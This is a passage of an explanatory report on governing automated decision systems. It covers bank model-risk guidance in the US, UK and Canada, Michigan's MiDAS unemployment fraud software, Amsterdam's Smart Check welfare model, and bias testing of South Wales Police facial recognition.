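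Critics worry that this leaves banks without help where they need it most. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes how bankers must work out many of the concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* counters that banks' existing duties still apply and that the exclusion "is not a reprieve". That is legally correct, but it gives validators no guidance on how to test a system that may answer the same question differently each time.

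When the OCC (2026) announced the new guidance, it said the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and does not seem to have been published by early December.

By June, examiners were already asking banks about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions that examiners may ask banks about AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Many banks below the $30 billion threshold may therefore face detailed questions about AI from their state examiners.

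On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. The OCC intended it mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 omits. Examiners are to look more at what could happen if a system fails than at how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2 excludes many rule-based processes from its definition of a model, so a bank could treat the same tool quite differently under the two documents.

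Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the November framework creates no new obligations for banks. Under the framework, the principles of model risk management may be instructive for these systems, and banks can adapt how often they validate a system and how independent the validators are. The framework gives validators a list of topics to raise, but no firm ground for refusing a system.

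### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian regulators have kept closer to the 2011 approach. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, took effect in May 2024. It covers banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Independent validation is one of its five principles, and each bank must make a named senior manager accountable for how it manages model risk. A bank that buys a model should make sure the model has met the bank's own validation standards, and should monitor its performance using the bank's own outcomes.

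Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, in proportion to their size and risk. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, and it does not exempt generative AI. A bank operating in both Toronto and New York may therefore have to validate a language model under the Canadian guideline even if the American one does not cover it.

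### Do validators reduce losses?

No study seems to have measured how much money model validators save a bank. Losses that a validator prevents leave no record, and SR 11-7 applied to all large American banks at once, so researchers had no obvious group to compare them with.

The nearest evidence concerns risk managers in general. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) rated American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using signs such as the chief risk officer's pay and rank. Companies with higher ratings before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. This fits the idea that risk managers' standing matters. But a cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, and the ratings did not measure the work of model validators.

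A less encouraging German study, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), found that banks allowed to use their own models to set their capital requirements systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain underreported it more. The models had to pass validation and get the supervisor's approval, but neither check removed the bias. The study did not compare strong validation teams with weak ones, and the bias might have been larger without any validation.

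The new $30 billion threshold may eventually allow a better test if banks just below it cut their validation teams and banks just above it do not. Researchers would need to know how many validators each bank employs and which models those validators rejected, but banks do not normally publish either.

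## Michigan's unemployment agency: automated fraud findings after staff cuts

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software issue fraud findings against benefit claimants. It later reversed about 70% of the findings it reviewed. The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), came with staff cuts. Charette reports in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that the state wanted to save money by eliminating more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff. According to the news outlet Bridge Michigan, the budget the governor signed in 2013 cut more than 500.

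MiDAS was automated decision software that followed rules people had written, rather than learning from past cases as a machine-learning model does. The rules were chains of if-then steps, which their writers called logic trees. Anyone who read them could see which answers led to a fraud finding, so MiDAS was easier to inspect than a sepsis model. But like the deployer of a machine-learning model, the agency still had to know whether the input data were complete, how often the findings were wrong and who could stop them.

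### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

Michigan law counts an overpayment as fraud only if the claimant caused it by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes how MiDAS went from mismatched records to a finding of fraud.

Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, but employers reported wages quarterly. MiDAS flagged a case when someone received wages and benefits in the same quarter. The agency asked the employer to split the wages by week. If the employer did not, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks.

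Suppose a landscaper earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and correctly claims $300 a week for the other eight. MiDAS would spread the wages over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so the landscaper would seem to have hidden earnings in the eight weeks without work. One of the plaintiffs, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

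MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and had them choose from eight answers to explain why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Three of the eight led to a fraud finding even if the claimant had denied any intent: "I needed the money", that somebody else had filed the claim, and that somebody else had reported for them. Claimants who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post were also found to have committed fraud.

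Many people had little chance to reply. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming. People who had chosen to go paperless got a generic email that did not mention fraud. The agency also kept writing to the same addresses after its letters had come back.

The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty, which was twice the benefits if they were under $500 and usually four times if they were more. Interest was 1% a month. The landscaper would owe $2,400 in benefits and $9,600 in penalties. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could demand payment, and later take the money from tax refunds and wages.

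### How many findings were wrong

The agency reviewed its fraud findings in stages, which produced three different error rates.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of computer-only findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All computer-only findings without an appeal, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings that the computer began and an investigator then handled, 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

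The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), and the others from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). For the roughly 40,000 findings MiDAS made alone, the better figure for the error rate is 85%. People often quote the 93% as the error rate for everything MiDAS did. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, for example, applies it to more than 60,000 findings.

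A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most of these claimants had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The reviewers also reversed every finding based on a failure to reply, without having to show that the claimant was honest. It is still fair to call the reversed findings wrong, because the law required intent and MiDAS could not establish it.

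The agency's figures also conflict on how often the software acted alone. In the 2017 review, computer-only findings made up 64% of the total. The federal court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". The two figures may use different definitions, since each case passed through several stages, most of which could be completed by either an employee or the software. An agency will struggle to evaluate its human oversight if it can't tell which findings a person made.

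### Whether human review helped

The cases were not randomly assigned, so the fall from 85% to 44% does not show that human review halved the error rate. The computer-only group probably contained more people who had never replied, and the reviewers reversed all findings of that kind, which alone would have widened the gap.

Human involvement could also be minimal. Sometimes an employee only clicked on a screen to record that no reply had arrived. Employees who made fraud findings themselves used the same logic trees as the software, so they could repeat its mistakes even if they didn't trust it. Automation bias may also have played a part.

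By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 fraud findings made with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, according to its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over the quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and got new information.

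More careful reviewers could have avoided some of the second kind of error by making a phone call. The first kind came from following a rule, so preventing it required changing the rule. In Allegheny County, the hotline staff corrected bad scores because they had other records to consult and were free to disagree. Michigan's reviewers often had no weekly wage records, and their instructions specified what to conclude without them.

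The agency's staff did much better when they looked at cases afresh. In 2015 the agency took back about 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge. By September its staff had rechecked 7,328 of them and upheld 582, or 8% (FOX 17, 2015). A state audit found that judges also upheld 8% of the fraud findings that came before them (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed*, 2016). People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so neither figure applies to all findings. But the recheck suggests that the agency still employed people who could recognise a bad finding.

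### Who knew about the faults

Bridge Michigan reports that before MiDAS, auditors had criticised the agency's staff for being too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud, which may have cost between $158 million and $278 million in overpayments over three years. CSG Government Solutions, a contractor that helped manage the project, recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture" of reluctance to find fraud. Staff considered such findings too punitive, and some of their reluctance was probably sound judgment about whether people had meant to deceive anyone.

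Warnings reached the agency within seven months of the launch. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes an April 2014 decision in which a judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS for a finding against a landscaping worker. The agency's representative conceded that the man had accurately reported quitting his job. In May CSG reported that the original documents behind cases converted from the old system were often missing. In September it added that the scanning software was not fully connected to MiDAS. A judge later reversed a finding against a man who had faxed his form to the agency, because MiDAS could not read the scan.

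CSG's reports mostly praised the system's efficiency, which may have made these remarks easy to overlook. Still, the agency had received written explanations of two serious faults almost a year before it stopped the automatic findings.

FAST Enterprises, the vendor, maintained that MiDAS had worked as the state intended. Kohl cites the company's statement that the state asked for the automatic findings to stop only after newspapers had made them a big enough issue. The evidence partly supports FAST. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Lawson, 2022), a federal judge's ruling in the claimants' case, cites testimony that the agency alone decided the rules. FAST also argued that the agency had treated claimants' failure to respond as fraud before the company arrived, which would mean the software applied an old policy to far more people.

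But FAST had configured the system, trained the agency's staff and built the templates for the agency's letters. Witnesses disagreed on whether FAST's employees had also helped to write the questions. FAST's defence is much more plausible for the rules than for the data faults, since the state is very unlikely to have intended to ignore claimants' faxes. Both sides were facing lawsuits, so each had a reason to blame the other.

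The state auditor began criticizing the system fairly late. A July 2015 memorandum found that the agency handled undeliverable mail badly. In April 2016, eight months after the automatic findings had ended, the auditor reported that the agency had failed to gather evidence and explain its accusations, and classed this failure in the most serious category of audit finding.

Claimants' lawyers had no access to the code, but they saw appeals surge and the accusations fail at hearings. They sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August. In November the US Department of Labor reported that the state's practices had violated federal law.

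### Missing skills, missing facts and money

Part of the problem was a lack of technical knowledge. The agency needed someone who understood how records moved from the old computer to the new one and which documents MiDAS could not read. In 2017 it still couldn't or wouldn't explain this. Its spokesman told the Free Press that most of the leadership had since changed and the new leaders were trying to find out.

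The agency needed staff with time to ask claimants and employers about the facts of each case, such as which weeks someone had worked and whether they had understood the form. Technical skill would not have supplied those facts. A programmer could confirm that MiDAS had correctly divided $6,500 by 13 without noticing that the landscaper had been out of work for eight weeks. According to Charette, the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold soon after the launch. With a third fewer staff, checking every case by hand would have meant about 7.5 times as many cases per employee.

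An evaluator could have found the problem with far less work by checking a random sample of 50 computer-only findings. About 42 would have been wrong, enough to show that the error rate was almost certainly above 70%. The fivefold rise was reason enough to draw such a sample.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for errors. It had owed the federal government almost $4 billion before MiDAS. Charette reports that penalties and interest increased a fund from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year, and that the agency defended the system against internal warnings. Officials may have taken the increase as a sign that the system was catching fraud, as they had hoped, so this doesn't prove that they knowingly kept false findings for the money.

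A later error suggests that money was not the whole explanation. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a state audit found that the agency had set penalties too low in about half of fraud cases, partly because it had programmed the software incorrectly. The agency may have missed $840 million, which it would presumably have noticed if it had understood its software and cared only about revenue.

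### Contract extensions, the settlement and the replacement

After August 2015 the agency required trained staff to review all potential fraud cases, but it kept MiDAS. It also extended FAST's contract year by year, including a $4.28 million extension in 2019. In June 2019 the governor put Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who had helped to expose the false findings, in charge of the agency. Gray knew the system's faults well, but the state still had to ask FAST to fix them, and it requested more than 150 changes during the pandemic. In July 2020 he acknowledged that the state was not well placed to replace FAST by late August, when the contract was due to expire. This is *lock-in*, where a deployer cannot leave a vendor without great expense or disruption because the vendor holds the code, data or know-how.

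The agency refunded about $20.8 million after its 2017 review, and the legislature cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. Claimants also sought damages for harm the accusations had caused, such as bankruptcies and lost homes. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed this in July 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan. About 3,200 people shared the settlement, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Many others could not join because the court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. State of Michigan (2022) describes both rulings. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still collecting from some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

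In November 2022 the agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement system for $78 million. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) promised that the agency would have easier access to its own data and could make changes faster. These improvements should reduce the technical dependence that Gray faced, if the agency employs people who can use the access. Reviewers still won't be able to determine from them whether a claimant worked in a particular week.

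The new system, now called MiUI, missed its 2025 target. NFIB's *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026* (2026) reports that technical problems delayed a launch planned for mid-December. The agency then scheduled a "partial launch" for 23 February 2026, covering the taxes that employers pay. The benefits side was to follow later, so claims for benefits stayed on the old system. The Michigan Chamber's *Michigan unemployment system replacement coming Feb. 23, what employers need to know* (2026) gives no date for moving them.

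## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: a city that built, tested and stopped

Amsterdam spent about four years developing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 and dropped it a few months later, whereas Michigan's agency let its software issue accusations for almost two years. City staff did most of the work on Smart Check, so the project shows what a public body can and can't achieve with its own experts.

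Much of what is known about the project comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Its main article is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the reporters the model and its documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

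### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator.

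The city wanted a model to make the first selection of people to investigate, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much assistance must repay it. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

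Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier applications or benefits, and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background indirectly.

The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which has a separate curve for each input showing how many points each value adds or subtracts. Training builds these curves through many small corrections, each aimed at the prediction errors that remain. To score an application, the model adds the points to a starting value and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an applicant starts at −0.2, assets add 0.4, earlier benefits add 0.3 and the number of addresses subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.4, which converts to a score of 0.60 (1 / (1 + e^−0.4)). Smart Check would flag this application because its score is above 0.56, and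 anyone could see from the points that assets had counted most. The curve would not show whether large assets really predict errors in applications or had merely made past caseworkers suspicious.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, staff saw whether the model had labelled an application worth investigating and which data had led to the label. One enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and somebody in another department made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. The city trained them to use the model's output and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias.

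### Learning from old investigations

The developers trained the model on data from 3,400 past investigations, and this data had several weaknesses. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data included few people they had not suspected. If caseworkers had wrongly judged one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to repeat the mistake. The city also admitted that its staff had to interpret what "worth investigating" meant, so two employees might have labelled the same application differently.

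According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, but caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people. In data where half the cases are positive, a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications were worth investigating, the same evidence would give odds of about 0.1 to 1 (0.075 × 1.27), or a probability of roughly 9%. Nobody knows the true share, but the model's threshold of 0.56 was likely to flag far too many people.

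### Three rounds of results

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged most often, something few organisations do before introducing a model. The table shows which groups the caseworkers and each version of the model wrongly flagged more often.

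| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

After the first result, the developers *reweighted* the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and faulty applications, so inputs correlated with nationality would count for less. The correction worked on the earlier applications, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

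The live pilot ran for several months in spring and summer 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also changed direction. The reporters found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not looked for.

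openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It says that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But it gives no figures for these claims, while the reporters worked from totals that the city itself had calculated. The comparison with caseworkers is weak in either account. A person reviewed the pilot applications too, according to the Pulitzer Center article, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Possibly staff checked the model's choices without making an independent selection of their own.

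The city had more reason to call the bias result inconclusive. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% less often to 62% more often. With three times as many wrong flags in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same 22% difference.

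All these results also depend on investigators' judgement of which flags were wrong. If investigators found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would have counted some wrong flags as right and hidden a bias against those applicants.

A higher threshold would probably have reduced the number of investigations, as Lighthouse Reports notes, but the choice of threshold would not explain why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. The city had some warning that this kind of correction can fail. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the city in October 2020. She found that formulas meant to make an algorithm fairer don't always do so, and that their success depends heavily on the quality of the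 original data.

### Why the error rates could not all be equal

Lighthouse Reports published several error rates for the first model. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (*false positive share*) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (*false discovery rate*) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
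| Share of sound applications flagged (*false positive rate*) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of applications worth investigating | 47% | 60% |

The model's false discovery rate (1 minus the PPV) was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The other error rates were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It considered the false discovery rate more a measure of the model's efficiency than of harm to vulnerable people.

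A simple relation explains why this choice left another rate unequal:

false positive share = share of sound applications × false positive rate

The share of all applicants wrongly flagged is 0.53 × 0.259 = 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 0.40 × 0.439 = 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7% as well, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 34% (0.137 / 0.40), against 25.9% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch people with sound applications would therefore still be more likely to be investigated than Dutch people with sound applications. To equalise that risk, the city would have to wrongly flag only about 10% of all non-Dutch applicants, against 13.7% of Dutch ones. The groups can be equal on both measures only if they have the same share of sound applications or the model never wrongly flags anyone.

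The gap in the false discovery rate can also widen. The simplest way to wrongly flag fewer non-Dutch applicants is to raise the score needed to flag them. The remaining flags are then more often right, so the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants falls further below the rate for Dutch applicants. Amsterdam changed the training weights instead of the threshold, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap still grew substantially.

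A better model can sometimes reduce several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in saying that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. But as long as the groups differ and the model makes mistakes, somebody has to choose which gap matters most. Correcting for nationality also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

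### What the city's expertise achieved

Amsterdam had people who knew how to look for these problems. openresearch.amsterdam describes an earlier bias analysis of a model for detecting illegal holiday rentals, and the City of Amsterdam's *Fairness handbook* teaches developers to check for bias throughout a project. In Rotterdam, the consultancy Accenture built a comparable welfare model, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023). Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether that model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. A city can still test a model it buys, so Amsterdam's decision to test matters more than who wrote the code.

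The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte, which was about 7% of the total. The share of outside work may be higher, because the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, was also a consultant to the city. The city warned that the total was an estimate, since various existing teams had contributed to the work.

Before the pilot, the city had set four goals: to detect more unlawful applications, reduce the proportion of false positives, reduce bias and make decisions easier to explain. It then measured the results and accepted them as evidence against the model. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved the project beforehand, so the live test revealed problems that their reviews had not.

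The goals listed on openresearch.amsterdam did not specify how much bias would be too much. De Koning and others on the team, who understood the model best, wanted about another 12 months to improve it. It took a politician, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, to stop the pilot in November 2023. He did so because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

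The city's technical work had flaws as well. When officials reran parts of their analysis for the reporters, they could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report, though they were in the same direction.

### Whether the city should have started

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had told the city to stop more than a year before the pilot. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of democratic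 control and to the use of age as a risk factor.

The developers removed age and reduced the number of inputs, but the city went ahead with the project. Members of the elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them instead of asking them to decide.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, also recommended ending the project. He argued that even if reweighting helped migrants as a group, the model might still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He objected more fundamentally to judging people by data about past behaviour. He suggested that the city instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

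Officials replied that the existing process harmed people too. Bodaar wanted to investigate only those who needed checking, and de Koning saw the pilot as a scientific test that the city could abandon if it failed. De Koning also thought the Participation Council would never have supported the project, because its members feared another scandal. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected to the way it ended, because the city went back to caseworkers whose selections were also biased.

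Berkers has a point, but the Participation Council was not defending the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said it had always considered the old system discriminatory. The council's figure of 3% also covers only fraud, while the model was meant to find honest mistakes too. A better figure would make the argument more precise but wouldn't settle it. Statisticians can estimate how many people the model would wrongly send to investigators and how many debts it would prevent, but not how many needless home visits are justified to prevent one debt, or whether the city may score every applicant to find a few. People who have been investigated know something about the burden of an investigation that was missing from the training data.

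Dutch experts and campaigners still disagree about this. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, but finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using them to detect fraud. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and has told agencies to stop using them now (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*).

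### After Smart Check

Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate. Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a mid-2024 draft letter to the city council, announced a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Unlike the old investigations, random checks could show how often caseworkers miss problems and whether they suspect some groups without good reason. They would also mean checking people whom nobody suspects. According to the letter, a second person reviews every decision on a welfare application.

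The city still uses algorithms in other work with low-income residents. Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes one, in use since July 2025, that identifies applications that qualify for relief from municipal taxes. A staff member makes the final decision. The tool helps people who have already applied, so it isn't quite what de Zwart proposed.

The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use. But its entry, last updated in September 2025, still says that the model treats most groups more equally than the old process and selects applications better than staff do.

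## British police facial recognition: the duty to check a vendor's product

Amsterdam could inspect Smart Check because its own staff had built it, but South Wales Police bought its facial recognition software from a vendor, NEC, which kept details of its training data secret. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force still had a duty to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. To find out, British police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, which could measure the software's errors without NEC's training data.

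### How a face becomes an alert

Before a deployment, police compile a watchlist of photographs, mostly taken in custody. The software converts each face into a *template*, a set of numbers describing its features. Cameras then film a street, and the software makes a template of every face it detects and compares it with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and if the score is above a threshold, an officer looks at the two pictures. If the officer thinks they show the same person, colleagues nearby may stop that person. The software immediately deletes the data of people who don't match.

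As with sepsis alerts, a lower threshold finds more of the right people and raises more false alarms. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but the police can change it in most systems.

South Wales Police used the software about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. On one day in a Cardiff shopping street, it produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who said he had been within range of the cameras, took the force to court.

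### Why the officer's check was not enough

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how their decisions might discriminate. It governs how they reach a decision, not the outcome, so Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. The judges saw no clear evidence that it was, but the force still had to take reasonable steps to find out, even while it was only trialling the software.

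A lower court had ruled for the force, partly because an officer checked every match. The Court of Appeal held that this "human failsafe" did not satisfy the duty. People also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. More importantly, checking matches did not tell the force whether its software was biased. It also may not remove a bias. If the software wrongly flagged Black people ten times as often as white people, and officers rejected nine in ten false matches in both groups, innocent Black people would still be ten times as likely as innocent white people to be stopped.

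A constable, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 of the force's alerts, of which 208 were false. Of the people falsely matched, 98.5% were "white north European", and he concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges pointed out that he did not know who had walked past without triggering an alert. If 5% of passers-by belonged to other groups, their false-match rate was less than a third of the white rate. If only 0.5% did, their rate was about three times as high as the white rate. The force could not check the proportion because, to protect privacy, it deleted the data of people who did not match.

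NEC's head of facial recognition gave evidence that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but said its exact makeup and sources were commercially sensitive. The judges accepted that this secrecy might be understandable, but ruled that it did not excuse the force, because a public body cannot delegate its equality duty to a vendor. South Wales Police had "never sought to satisfy themselves, either directly or by way of independent verification".

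The ruling made the police force responsible for checking the product and did not order the vendor, NEC, to disclose anything. In *Burning Bridges*, Zalnieriute criticises the court for not demanding transparency about technology that companies protect as trade secrets. That criticism is fair if outsiders need to know why a system is biased, but a force can find out whether it is biased by testing it on people whose identities it knows. Secrecy would be a much more serious obstacle if a vendor also forbade such tests.

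Bridges won on two other grounds. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, and its data protection assessment was deficient. The Court of Appeal rejected his argument on proportionality because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor. They also rejected his challenge over the adequacy of the force's policy document, saying the lower court had not needed to decide that question.

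### NPL's test on the street

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports NPL's test for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). NPL recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies for acting extras. In July and August 2022, the recruits mingled with the crowds at four live deployments in London and one in Cardiff. They had a barcode scanned after each walk past the cameras, so NPL had the information that Edgell lacked.

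NPL then replayed the police video through NEC's software. It measured recognition by putting the participants on the watchlist. For false matches, it took them off and compared them with about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, split equally between six groups by ethnicity and sex. This watchlist was about 20 times larger than any the police had used, and produced enough of these rare errors to study. Each measure used about 4,000 walks.

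| Threshold | Walks recognised | Asian people falsely matched (of 98) | Black people falsely matched (of 111) | White people falsely matched (of 170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Women and men had similar numbers of false matches. With slightly looser settings for detecting faces, recognition at 0.60 rose to 89% and the number of falsely matched people rose to seven.

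False matches become rarer as the watchlist gets shorter. NPL estimated that with a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, the looser settings would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000. That is about six false alerts on a day when 35,000 people walk down Oxford Street. A threshold of 0.62 would produce one or two false alerts that day, and a threshold of 0.56 would produce about 23.

Mansfield also estimated rates for a watchlist that resembled the people the Met arrests, using still photographs of the participants. At a threshold of 0.56, the software would wrongly flag about 1 in 920 Black women, 1 in 1,000 Black men and 1 in 1,000 Asian men, compared with 1 in 5,800 white men. The rates for white and Asian women were below 1 in 10,000. NPL advised police to use 0.60 or higher where possible, because it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that level.

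That finding is weaker than it sounds. None of the seven people falsely matched at 0.60 was white, though white people made 45% of the walks. If every group had the same risk, the chance of this would be about 1.5% (0.55^7). This rough check, made after seeing the result, suggests that the difference shrank along with the number of errors but may not have disappeared.

### Searching the police database

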